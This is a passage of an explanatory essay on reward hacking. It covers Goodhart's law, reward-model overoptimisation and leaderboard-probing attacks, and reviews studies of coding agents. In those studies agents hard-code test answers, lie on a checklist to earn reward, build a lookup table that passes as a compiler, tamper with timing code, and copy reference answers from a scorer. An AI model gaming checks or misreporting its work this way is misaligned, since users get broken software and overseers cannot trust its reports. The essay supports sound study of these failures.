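In use, the monitor should keep flagging about 5 percent of first actions, so the developers still know which sessions to examine, while the user gets the corrected version. Because training ignores the first action, the model also gains nothing by misbehaving to earn a reward for the repair.

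The main technical risk is that training on second tries also changes first tries, because the same weights produce both. A fall in the 5 percent figure would reveal this, unless the model had changed for another reason. The developers could then put the correction into an adapter, a small set of extra weights that they switch on only after a flag, and leave the original weights unchanged.

The proposal included no experiment, so its benefits remain untested. Song and colleagues' work on second answers after a critique offers only indirect evidence that training on a correction can leave first attempts as they were or alter them greatly, at least when the aim is accuracy.

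The design also has limits that an adapter would not remove. The second try trains the system against the monitor, so the system may learn to pass the monitor's check without correcting the fault. The system must also hold back the first action until the monitor has checked it, or be able to undo it, because a second try does not help if, for example, an agent has already deleted the only copy of a file.

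### Which costs can go and which must stay

Designers can remove the penalty for being stopped, as long as the learning method does not treat the forced action as the system's own choice. Orseau and Armstrong's proofs cover Q-learning, Safe Sarsa and an idealised agent that no computer could run, but not the policy-search methods used to train language models. Designers can also score a system's admission of a fault separately, so that it isn't penalised for admitting it. This has worked in OpenAI's early tests.

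A system need not lose any reward for an error it repairs before the end. But a bonus for the repair would be dangerous, because the system could introduce an error in order to fix it, much as the simulated cyclist rode in circles to collect its bonus. The formula that Ng and colleagues proved safe would subtract as much for introducing the error as it adds for removing it, apart from discounting.

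Designers must still penalise failure at the end of an attempt, along with any way of avoiding the task that the system can choose for itself. Leaving an attempt out of training is reasonable after a power cut unrelated to the task. If the system can trigger the exclusion, as Composer could with an invalid call, the attempt should count as a failure. Designers face a related choice when a monitor flags an attempt and they must decide whether to drop or penalise it. Avoiding the task is sometimes right, for example by asking a question, but it needs a penalty that makes trying the better option once success is likely enough.

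Time spent on repairs also has a real cost, but it need not be the same at every point. Cursor charges Composer for its effort x, a weighted combination of tokens, tool calls and turns, according to

C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1 − q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

where k and q set the shape of the curve. With k = 1 and q = 0.5, the first three units of effort cost 2 points, but three more units after 99 cost only 0.3. A late repair in a long task is therefore cheap, while needless steps on an easy request remain expensive.

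None of these charges would catch the hard-coded function in the duration task, which earns the full reward without needing a way out.

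## When does raising a measure stop serving the goal?

The hard-coded function illustrates Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) traces this wording to Keith Hoskin (1996) and many of the ideas behind it to Donald Campbell (1969) and Charles Goodhart (1975).

The adage is too general to guide a designer, who needs to know which measures can mislead and how far a system can raise them before they do.

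### When a better score can mean a worse result

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give the idea an exact form. They compare two reward functions, which are rules for assigning rewards. One is the displayed measure. The other is the true reward, which expresses the goal as a number. The pair is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

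J_displayed(π) < J_displayed(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

where J is the total reward a policy earns on average. Switching from π to π′ then raises the displayed measure and lowers the true reward. If no two policies are related in this way, the pair is unhackable, and no improvement in the displayed measure can do harm.

Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each room has a true value, but the measure shown to the robot may leave out a room or give the same value to rooms whose true values differ.

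| True values (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Displayed values | Hackable? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes: the attic alone outscores the bedroom and kitchen together |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes: the attic and bedroom outscore the kitchen alone, but are worth 2.5 against 3 |

The displayed measure can leave out a detail as long as the missing details never outweigh the ones it includes.

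These answers assume that the robot always cleans the same rooms, which gives it only eight possible policies. If it can also choose at random, the first pair becomes hackable. A robot that cleans the attic half the time and does nothing else earns 0.5 on both measures. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen earns 0 on the displayed measure, but its work is worth 1.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, in every environment they consider, a pair of rewards is unhackable over the set of all policies, including random ones, only if one of the rewards is the same for every policy or both rank all policies identically. A policy's total reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation. Outside those two cases, some small change in these frequencies raises one reward and lowers the other. For example, the robot could clean the attic 1 percentage point more often and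 the kitchen 2 points less often, which raises the displayed measure by 0.01 and lowers the true reward by 0.01.

It doesn't help to consider only policies that score nearly as well as possible on the displayed measure, or only those that are almost free of randomness. Both sets still leave room for small changes that raise the measure but set back the goal.

Restricting the system to a finite list of policies helps. For any true reward and any finite list that contains at least two policies with different behaviour, there is an unhackable measure that is neither constant nor a copy of the true ranking. A developer choosing among five finished models has such a list. But the proof constructs the measure from the true reward, which the developer usually can't compute. Training a language model is closer to the unrestricted case, because it shifts the probabilities of many outputs by small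 amounts. Even so, a model of fixed size can't represent every possible policy.

A system will not necessarily exploit a hackable pair. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict, because it counts policies that no training run would find. They also noted in 2022 that developers had usually been able to avoid reward hacking with some care.

Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan propose a looser definition in *Correlated Proxies* (2024). They require the displayed measure to correlate with the true reward when a base policy, such as a typical human driver, is acting. Reward hacking then occurs when a policy optimised for the measure earns less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also calls this definition less strict than the earlier one.

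A system can game a measure before its true performance falls, and the duration task shows that both definitions miss this. Hard-coding raised the visible score from 8 to 10 and left the hidden score at 6. If the hidden tests stand for the true reward, that reward did not change, so neither definition counts the hard-coding as hacking. A reversal appears only in comparison with another program, such as one that follows the general rule but has a small error and passes 9 tests of each kind. The hard-coded version scores higher than that program on the visible tests but is clearly worse.

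### Choosing the best of n answers

The theorem establishes that harmful improvements exist, but not when a system will reach them. Gao and colleagues measured this for reward models, which predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward. They had this model label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels. The smaller models' scores served as the displayed measure.

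In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and the displayed measure picks one. The larger n is, the harder the method optimises. Gao and colleagues express the amount of optimisation as the KL divergence between the resulting policy and the starting model, which for this method is log n − (n − 1)/n. If d is the square root of that divergence, the true reward follows

R(d) = d(α − βd)

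where the starting model's average is 0 and one unit is a standard deviation of the true reward. The coefficient α sets how fast the true reward rises at first, and β sets how soon further optimisation starts to do damage. The table uses the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| d | Number of answers, n (approximate) | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 150 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 22,000 | 0.75 |
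| 4 | 24 million | 0 |

Choosing among 22,000 answers takes about 150 times as much computation as choosing among 150, and the result is no better than choosing among 6. The displayed score normally keeps rising, so it can't be used to detect the problem.

The peak is at d = α/(2β) and its height is α²/(4β), so halving β doubles both. In the experiments, β fell smoothly as the reward model grew. More training data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

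Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, then tested it on up to 60,000. It predicted the new results well, which is stronger evidence for the formula than a good fit to the original data.

### The form for reinforcement learning

When Gao and colleagues trained the language model on the displayed measure instead, the true reward followed a different curve:

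R(d) = d(α − β log d)

With α = 1 and β = 0.5, which are also invented values, the true reward peaks at about 1.36 when d is 2.7 and returns to zero when d is 7.4. The formula probably fails very close to d = 0, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

The values of d for the two methods are not comparable. Reinforcement learning moved the model much further from its starting point for the same improvement, partly because some changes to a model affect neither reward. When Gao and colleagues plotted true reward against displayed reward, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak in true reward.

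A larger language model gained less from the optimisation because its answers were better to begin with, but its true reward peaked at almost the same divergence as the smaller model's. Penalising drift from the starting model, as some versions of GRPO do, had the same effect on the true reward as stopping the training early, and did not produce a better model at any given distance from the start. Gao and colleagues warn that the result for the penalty may depend heavily on the training settings.

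### Why the true reward falls instead of levelling off

An imperfect measure need not make things worse. Suppose the displayed score is the true quality of an answer plus random noise, both normally distributed and independent of each other. Selecting high scores then selects partly for quality and partly for luck. On average, each extra point of displayed score brings

Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

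points of true quality. If the two variances are equal, half of every gain is real, and if the noise has four times the variance of quality, a fifth is. In either case, the true reward keeps rising. This is regressional Goodhart, one of four types in a classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant that Gao and colleagues apply to their results.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation produces answers unlike any the reward model learned from. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the reward model may give a high score to an answer that is ten times too long. In causal Goodhart, the measure relies on a feature that accompanies quality but doesn't cause it. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes a similar case, in which models trained to find pneumonia in X-rays learned to recognise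 scans from hospitals with high pneumonia rates. The models did much worse on unfamiliar scans.

The fourth type is adversarial Goodhart, in which the system deliberately manipulates the measure. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this and warned that their formulas might not hold for models that could.

If unfamiliar answers cause most of the fall, collecting new judgments on the answers the model now writes should help. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the training into k equal stages, and training a new reward model for each, would add βd log k to the formula for reinforcement learning. In the example above, four stages would raise the true reward at d = 2.7 from 1.36 to about 3.2. They did not test this, and the calculation assumes that α and β stay the same at every stage. It can't hold for an unlimited number of stages, because the added term would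 grow forever. Fresh feedback also would not remove the loss from random noise.

### What later work confirms and revises

The 2022 experiments used old GPT-3 models with at most 6 billion parameters, so their coefficients are a poor guide to current systems, but later studies have tested the shape of the curves.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues studied methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, with no separate reward model. They used GPT-4's verdicts in place of the true reward. The formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fitted these results, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Over-optimisation can therefore happen even when the model has no visible score to raise. Correcting for answer length, an obvious possible cause, did not prevent it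 and may have made it worse.

Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. In their model, the quality of possible answers is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the designer has M comparisons between pairs of answers. If K is the KL divergence from the starting policy, the average gain in true reward is at most

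σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given question. The first term in the minimum makes the ceiling proportional to d, which matches the early rise in the 2022 curves. The second sets a limit that no amount of optimisation can pass, because the comparisons contain only so much information. Even if every answer is relevant to every question, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises this limit only from 3.8σ to 5.2σ.

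Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with reward models. One with 70 billion parameters stood in for the human, and smaller ones, with 0.6 to 4 billion, served as the displayed measure. The team chose among up to 8,192 answers per question. The highest true reward grew roughly with the square root of log M. For the smallest model, this form explained 99.2 percent of the variation, against 57.1 percent for growth in proportion to M. Growth in proportion to log M did almost as well, at 99.0 percent, so the smallest model's results don't show which is right. Tests on the larger models favoured the square root.

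The safe amount of optimisation therefore grows with the data, but very slowly. But the theory gives only an upper limit on the gain, and does not explain why the true reward falls when a system optimises a badly fitted measure. Aouad and colleagues also list human preferences and actual policy training as future work.

### How repeated scores reveal a hidden test

A held-out measure can lose its value without anyone training on it directly. Suppose a competition organiser keeps 1,000 yes-or-no labels secret but shows competitors the exact accuracy of every submission. A competitor can submit any set of answers, change one, and submit again. If the accuracy rises by 0.1 percentage points, the new answer is right, and if it falls, the old one was. After about 1,000 changes, the competitor has a perfect score without having looked at the data.

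Random guessing works faster. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack in which a competitor submits k sets of random answers and combines the ones that scored at least 50 percent by majority vote. A slightly stronger version also uses the others, by reversing every answer in them. With n = 1,000 labels and k = 400 submissions, it works as follows:

1. Each random submission gets about 50 percent right, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points. Its average distance from 50 percent, in either direction, is about 1.26 points.
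2. The competitor reverses every submission that scored below 50 percent. The 400 sets of answers are now right 51.26 percent of the time on average.
3. For each label, the competitor takes the majority vote. The right answer gets about 205 of the 400 votes on average, with a standard deviation of 10.
4. The right answer therefore wins if the vote falls no more than about half a standard deviation below its average.

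In the normal approximation, the last step gives z = √(2k/(πn)) ≈ 0.50, so the combined submission's displayed accuracy is about 69 percent. Its accuracy on new data is 50 percent, because it uses only information from the scores about these particular labels. The displayed accuracy of Blum and Hardt's simpler version would be about 64 percent.

A competitor who picked the best of the 400 random submissions would see a score of only about 55 percent. Most of the excess comes from using earlier scores to design a later submission, which statisticians call adaptive analysis. The usual formulas for a margin of error assume that the analyst chose all the submissions before seeing any score. With k submissions and n test examples, the largest error grows with √(log k / n) without adaptation, but with √(k/n) under this attack.

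### Showing only clear improvements

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, limits what competitors learn from each submission. The organiser chooses a margin, for example 2 percentage points. If a submission beats the competitor's previous best score by more than the margin, the organiser shows the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of the margin. Otherwise the organiser shows the previous best score again.

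Suppose the leaderboard shows 50 percent for the first random guess. About one guess in 10 will exceed 52 percent and produce a new score. If that score is 52, only about one in 175 will exceed 54 percent, and once the leaderboard shows 54, only about one in 13,000 will exceed 56. The 400 guesses will typically reveal about three scores, too few for the majority vote to work, and the leaderboard will stop at about 54 percent instead of 69.

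The proof uses the same idea. With a margin of 2 points, no competitor can receive more than about 50 improvements, however many submissions they make. This limits the number of possible feedback histories, and therefore the number of submissions that feedback could have led to, so the organiser can apply the usual error bound to all of them at once. With a suitable margin, the error for k submissions and n labels is at most of the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), so it grows very slowly with the number of submissions. But halving the error takes about eight times as many labels, compared with four times as many for an ordinary survey. Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, reduced this to between five and six times with a randomised version.

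The Ladder also hides small but real improvements. To hide fewer of them, Blum and Hardt offer a version that sets the margin by a significance test, so that a small difference in score is enough when two submissions are similar. They call the test primarily heuristic, and the proof doesn't cover it. A competitor could climb the leaderboard by changing two answers at a time, because they would get a new score whenever both changes were right.

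Competitors with several accounts cause another problem. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) concludes that something like the Ladder is inevitable, but that the number of labels needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) describes a more general method by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues. The analyst has access to the held-out data only through a differentially private algorithm, which adds enough randomness that no single record noticeably affects the answer. The analyst can then reuse the data for different questions, whereas the Ladder only tracks the best result so far.

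Real competitors may do much less damage than these attacks. When Blum and Hardt rescored a Kaggle competition with the Ladder, using 1,785 usable submissions from 200 teams, the ranking was almost the same as under Kaggle's ordinary scores because there had been little overfitting to correct. They suggest that people who use a test only to check whether their latest work is clearly better are in effect already following the Ladder. Hardt argues in his later book, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, that if progress in artificial intelligence is real, benchmarks must in some sense have worked.

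An automated system can submit far more often than a person and can use every change in the score. Coding agents already overfit to tests they can see. If a developer runs hidden tests after every edit and shows the agent the results, those tests become part of the measure the agent is shown, even if it never reads them.

### The goblins

Training can also amplify a bias too small to notice in a single answer. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports a harmless example. After GPT-5.1 launched, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175 percent and "gremlin" by 52 percent. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include both words in their check.

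The main source of the goblin mentions was "Nerdy", an optional personality instructed to use playful language. It produced 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of the mentions, nearly 80 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. The instructions explained part of this difference. OpenAI also audited the reward it had used to train the personality, comparing answers that mentioned the creatures with answers to the same problems that did not. In 76.2 percent of the datasets, the reward favoured the answers that mentioned them.

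The same slight bias in the reward can have a larger effect when optimisation is stronger. In a formula that Aouad and colleagues use for an idealised kind of reinforcement learning, training multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(λ × reward), where λ is the strength of the optimisation, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose 1 answer in 1,000 mentions a goblin, and such answers score 0.1 higher than otherwise equal ones. After training, about 3 answers in 1,000 mention a goblin if λ = 10, and about 52 do if λ = 40.

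OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, yet mentions of goblins increased by almost the same proportion without them. OpenAI's explanation is that the habit spread to answers given without the instructions, and that a loop then reinforced it. Rewarded answers contained goblins, some of the model's answers became examples for later training, and models trained on those examples mentioned goblins more. The Nerdy personality was never available in GPT-5.5, but that model mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI found many examples containing goblins in GPT-5.5's training data, which supports the explanation, but it reports no experiment that removed only the loop.

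OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the creatures out of its training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training, so the company added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress the creatures. A goblin in one playful answer was not a mistake, and a reward that scores answers one at a time can't detect that a model is repeating itself across thousands of conversations.

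### Four conditions for gaming

According to the theory, four conditions together make gaming likely. First, the measure has to be imperfect, which Skalse and colleagues' theorem suggests is nearly always the case. Second, raising the measure some other way has to be easier than doing the work. In the duration task, two hard-coded lines are easier to write than a general rule. If the visible tests covered thousands of different durations, the general rule would be the shorter program, and the measure would be safer, though still imperfect.

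The system must then optimise hard enough to find the shortcut and favour it. It may miss the shortcut in a single answer, but is much more likely to find it when choosing among 22,000 answers or training on thousands of attempts. The fourth condition is that the system gets enough feedback on the same measure to tell which changes raise it. An exact score after every attempt gives far more of this information than an occasional notice of a clear improvement. New judgments of the system's latest answers can make gaming less likely, because the designer can use them to correct the measure.

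## What do AI agents do when they can see their score?

All four conditions can hold within a single session, without any training. The agent's weights stay the same, but its context (the text it works from) keeps growing. After ten rounds, the context contains ten attempts, their results and the agent's comments on them, all of which influence the next attempt. Gaming that develops this way is called in-context reward hacking.

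### Essays, checklists and word games

Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, observed reward hacking in personal essays for college applications. One copy of a language model, the judge, scored an essay from 1 to 10 and suggested improvements. A second copy, the author, read the scores and suggestions and rewrote the essay. The two repeated this cycle five times. The researchers started from 23 human-written essays and hired readers with a background in the humanities to score every version by the same criteria. Three readers scored each version, and no reader saw two versions from the same sequence.

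When GPT-3.5 both rewrote and judged the essays, it gave the originals scores similar to those from human readers. Its scores then rose well above the readers' scores, which fell in the last round. The judge and the readers agreed closely only on grammar and punctuation. The readers thought the essays' depth, detail and style stopped improving after the first rewrite or got worse.

A third copy of GPT-3.5 scored each version without seeing the earlier ones, and its scores stayed close to the readers'. So the model could judge the essays reasonably well when it hadn't taken part in the revisions. The gap between the judge's scores and the readers' also became statistically insignificant when the judge and the author saw different numbers of earlier versions. Pan and colleagues suggest that sharing a history leads the judge and the author to misread the criteria in the same way. Shared weights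 can't be the whole explanation, because the third copy had the same weights. GPT-4 inflated its scores less, and the readers' scores for its later essays went up.

*Feedback Loops with Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (2024), published at about the same time by Alexander Pan, Erik Jones and colleagues, describes an experiment in which a model revised tweets to increase engagement and the tweets also became more toxic. The measure left out this harmful side effect, whereas the essay judge misjudged the quality it was supposed to measure.

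*Honesty to Subterfuge* (McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a visible score can lead a model to lie. In one task, a user asks the model to confirm that a checklist for an expensive training run is complete. The model was responsible for some of the items and has not done them. It earns 1 for reporting that everything is complete and −1 otherwise, so an honest report always earns −1. After a low score, the program shows the model its reward, prompts it to reflect on how to do better, and lets it try again with the earlier attempts still in view.

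GPT-4o mini never gamed this task in 10,000 single attempts, but did so in 2 percent of sessions with repeated attempts. More tries alone can't explain the difference. With no cases in 10,000, the rate per attempt is probably below 0.03 percent, so even ten independent attempts would produce a case less than about 0.3 percent of the time. The other three models' rates were just above zero in single attempts and rose to as much as 97 percent with repeated attempts.

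The user's message included "I'll check later to make sure you didn't lie", so the models had little reason to think the user wanted a false report. But they could only get a good score by gaming the task, whereas many real tasks also offer an honest way to score well. The results show that repeated low scores can lead a model to game a task, but they are a poor guide to how often this happens in ordinary work. In the most extreme task, where the model could edit its own reward function, reflection alone never led it to do so. GPT-4o mini did so in rare cases after the researchers trained it on its high-scoring attempts at easier tasks.

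A model that has found a trick usually keeps using it. In an experiment from *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), three models each played 20 series of ten Wordle games, in which the player guesses a hidden word, with the earlier games in each series kept in context. The environment contained a way to get at the solution. The models often played several games before exploiting it, but then almost always exploited it again. Two other models never exploited it. The models probably repeated the trick because the context now contained an example of it working.

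### When the feedback is wrong

A score can also lead an agent to spoil work that was already right. Suppose the developer in the duration task accidentally swaps two expected results, so the tests expect 120 for "45m" and 45 for "2h". A correct function then passes 8 of the 10 visible tests, and both failures are due to the developer's mistake. The agent should leave the function alone and point out the error. If it changes the code until all ten tests pass, it raises its score but breaks the function.

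In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) set up this situation in 184 programming problems. For each problem, they swapped the expected outputs of two visible tests. After each attempt, the model saw one visible test that its program had failed and could then revise the program. They measured the program's real quality with hidden tests, all of them correct. A correct program fails only the two swapped tests, so a model that has solved the problem gets only misleading feedback.

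The six models tested were GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, two open models with 8 billion parameters and a further-trained version of each. All six wrote worse programs by the end of the session than at the start. For most, the largest drop came at the first revision. GPT-5 tended to change its program to suit a wrong test, then change it back when a correct test failed. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs kept getting worse, although they improved from round to round when the tests were correct.

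Some models wrote the wrong answers into the code as special cases, and some bent a general rule to fit them. For most models, the most common error was solving a different problem from the one described, which accounted for 40 to 70 percent of cases. The model apparently took the failed test as evidence that it had misunderstood the task. This is closer to misplaced trust than to cheating, since people do sometimes describe a task badly and test it correctly. The user still gets code that doesn't do what the description asked, and the error is harder to spot than a hard-coded answer.

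The table shows how often each kind of error occurred in one of the small models, Qwen3-8B.

| Version of the model | Hard-coded answer | Bent rule | Different problem | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 73 | 67 | 89 | 229 |
| After training on correct feedback | 435 | 171 | 249 | 855 |
| After training that included swapped tests | 15 | 6 | 64 | 85 |

The increase after ordinary training is surprising because the reward was the share of hidden tests passed, so the model got no reward for passing the visible ones. Chen and colleagues attribute the increase to over-reliance on feedback. The feedback was reliable in training, and following it usually increased the reward. The counts may exaggerate the change, though, because a model that is better at programming starts with more correct programs that it can break.

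Adding swapped tests to the training data mostly solved the problem for this model. Its accuracy rose from 47.7 to 50.5 percent over the session, whereas without the swapped tests it fell from 47.0 to 41.4 percent. The other small model improved less, from 196 errors to 119. Qwen3-8B also did slightly worse on a separate benchmark with correct tests, probably because it had become more reluctant to accept feedback in general.

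### Visible and hidden results on large tasks

On larger jobs, the visible score can stop distinguishing good work from bad. In SpecBench, models of every strength passed nearly all the visible tests and differed mainly on the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues found that the gap between visible and hidden pass rates tended to grow with program size. The worst gap was 21 percentage points when the reference solution had fewer than 10,000 lines. Above 25,000 lines it was 100 points, meaning that a program passed every visible test and no hidden one. Size explained only about a fifth of the variation, and some small tasks had gaps too.

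The most blatant case came from OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, which had to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run. Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored their outputs in a table of 2,900 lines. Its "compiler" matched each test program to its entry in the table and returned the stored output. It passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

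Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. But the search program that managed the run selected versions by their visible score, so it chose the table. Both the agent and the selection rule therefore contributed to the result. A person choosing by test count alone would have made the same mistake.

Such exploits were rare. More often, an agent built features that worked separately but not together. One database program passed all the visible tests but only 35 percent of the hidden ones, because it handled each kind of request in separate code that shared no information with the rest. Zhao and colleagues say this is not deliberate reward hacking, which is hard to reconcile with their counting every gap between visible and hidden test results as gaming.

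When the agents could see tests that combined several features, the gap on the database task shrank from 35 points to 9. It grew by 25 points on the compiler task and barely changed on several others. More informative visible tests seem to help when the agent can do the work but doesn't know it's missing. They don't give the agent an ability it lacks. More rounds of revision didn't reliably close the gap either, and in several settings it widened.

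*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents the vaguer assignment of building another agent from a written description. In ten "creation" tasks, the builder had to make an agent from scratch, such as one that translates scientific PDFs. The builder saw two example cases and could submit its work for scores and comments on those cases. Six hidden cases then tested the finished agent, including on requirements that the description stated but the examples did not cover.

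Eleven of the 50 creation runs finished development with at least 90 points out of 100 on the examples but averaged 9.9 on the hidden cases. Only one of the eleven is known to have hard-coded its two examples, and much of the shortfall across the creation runs came from agents that did not work. Of 270 hidden-case runs the team traced, 157 failed a basic validity check, nearly always because the delivered agent crashed or ran out of time.

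Selecting the runs with the highest visible scores also exaggerates the gap, because some of them will have been lucky on the two examples. When Wang and colleagues rebuilt all ten agents with more time per case and somewhat different requirements, the agents averaged 70.3 on the examples and 31.5 on the hidden cases. The gap is still large, but these averages are a fairer estimate of the performance a customer would get.

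The clearest evidence of overfitting comes from five other tasks, in which builders had to improve an agent that already worked. The visible and hidden cases came from the same pool, so the hidden ones were not designed to test anything different. The builders' chosen versions gained 13.1 points on the visible cases and 1.8 on the hidden ones. On one benchmark, two builders wrote rules that matched keywords and sent familiar tasks to prepared instructions. Their visible scores rose by 8.1 and 59.4 points, but their hidden scores each fell by about 15.

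Builders do not necessarily do better without examples. Wang and colleagues varied the number of visible cases in two creation tasks and compared the hidden scores, averaged over three builds.

| Task | No visible cases | Two visible cases | Four visible cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating scientific PDFs | 0.0 | 34.3 | 33.2 |
| Making editable slides from documents | 4.2 | 33.5 | 15.2 |

Two examples made a large difference, even though builders often overfit to them. An example shows the builder how to start the agent and what the agent has to deliver, which is hard to get right from a description alone. Two more examples brought no benefit and may have hurt results on the slides task, but three builds per condition are too few to be sure. Builders also ignored some of the feedback. In eight of ten runs by one model on tasks that added features to existing software, the final version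 still violated a requirement named in the comments.

### Two agents in the same loop

Different agents can respond to the same visible score in opposite ways. Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues ran Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code three times each on a real product task (*Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, 2026). The agent had to write a program that reads the transcript of a recording, identifies the Quran verses recited in it, and splits the transcript by verse. It started from a nearly empty file and had an hour or 30 experiments, whichever ended first. In each experiment, it changed the program, ran the scorer and kept the change if the score improved, a pattern known as autoresearch.

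The score measured error, so lower was better, and a program that did nothing scored 2. In the first study, the agents were scored on the same 258 recordings they could practise on. When a program got a recording wrong, the score report listed the correct verse numbers.

All six runs arrived at much the same general method. The three Claude Code runs stopped after 12 or 13 experiments, when progress levelled off, and declined to add special cases for single recordings. The Codex runs continued for up to 30 experiments. They were only modestly ahead after 13 and gained most of their final lead later, largely by hard-coding answers for individual recordings, which the instructions did not forbid. One Codex program, for example, linked a single garbled transcript directly to the right verse.

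For the second study, the researchers set aside 107 recordings as a hidden test, told both agents about it, removed the correct answers from the score report and isolated each run from the others. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Result | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| First study: error on the visible recordings | 0.078 | 0.007 |
| First study: verse numbers written into the program | 0 | 19 to 41 per run |
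| Second study: error on the visible recordings | 0.069 | 0.020 |
| Second study: error on the hidden recordings, verse identification and splitting only | 0.121 | 0.085 |

Codex's final programs in the second study contained no hard-coded verse numbers. The researchers had made four changes at once, so nobody can tell which of them stopped the hard-coding. Askarbekuly and colleagues expect that telling the agents about the hidden test explains only part of the effect, since the other changes made memorised answers useless or harder to obtain.

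On the hidden set, Codex's programs were better than Claude Code's at identifying and splitting verses, although the researchers had expected Codex's work to transfer badly. An agent that games a visible measure can evidently also do good general work, and judging Codex only by its hard-coded answers would have meant rejecting the better program. The table omits a third part of the score, which tests whether a program rejects recordings that aren't recitations. The hidden set contained only two of these, and one Codex program got one wrong, which added 0.5 to its error. With three runs per agent on one task, the ranking may not hold elsewhere.

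The loop also built a useful program almost from scratch, with an hour of automatic feedback. The best program had a hidden error of 0.079, compared with 0.760 for the hand-built system that the product was using, and it has since replaced that system. The comparison isn't quite fair, since nobody had tuned the old system to this score.

### Overfitting and tampering

Most of these agents overfitted, writing programs that worked on the visible cases but failed on others. An agent can do this by accident, as with the database that couldn't combine features, or on purpose, as with the compiler that was really a table. Tampering is different because the agent changes the scorer or takes the answer from it, so its score no longer depends on its work.

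OpenAI's o3 model did both kinds of tampering in tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest AI* describes a timed task in which o3 replaced the timing functions with code that reported falsely short times. In another task, o3 searched the running test program for the reference answer and submitted it as its own. METR found that o3 gamed the test in roughly 1 to 2 percent of cases.

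An agent's behaviour depends partly on what its environment allows. The scorer in the recitation task was read-only, so the agents could memorise answers but couldn't edit the test. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) built an environment where agents could do either. Askarbekuly and colleagues report that both Codex and Claude Code gamed it openly. Claude Code's restraint in the recitation task is therefore not a fixed trait.

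Agents also use sources of information that nobody meant to give them. While researchers were preparing the second recitation study, a Codex run found a Claude Code run's unfinished solution through a shared version history, and Claude Code twice saved notes for "future runs" in its long-term memory. The researchers discarded the affected runs. Neither agent had broken a rule, because the instructions did not mention these sources.

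More capable models do not consistently game more or less. GPT-4 inflated its essay scores less than GPT-3.5, and stronger models had smaller gaps in SpecBench, but stronger models gamed the checklist task more often. The results probably differ because a better writer or programmer can raise the score by doing better work, whereas only a false report could raise the checklist score. Rogero claims that more capable models game in more sophisticated ways. This could be true even if they game less often, since a model that rarely needs a shortcut may still be better at finding one.

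### Does seeing the scorer cause gaming?

An agent may see example cases, its own score, or the code that calculates the score, and these could have quite different effects. Examples clearly helped the builders in AgentSWE. A score alone shows the agent which changes raise it, and repeated scores can reveal the answers. The scoring code shows exactly which checks a shortcut would have to pass.

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) found that o3 gamed its score over 43 times more often on a set of tasks where it could see the scoring function than on another set where it generally could not. METR suspected that visibility was the reason, but noted that the first set was also harder on average and asked the model to get the best possible score instead of just completing a task. Either difference could encourage gaming, so the 43-fold increase can't be attributed to visibility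 alone.

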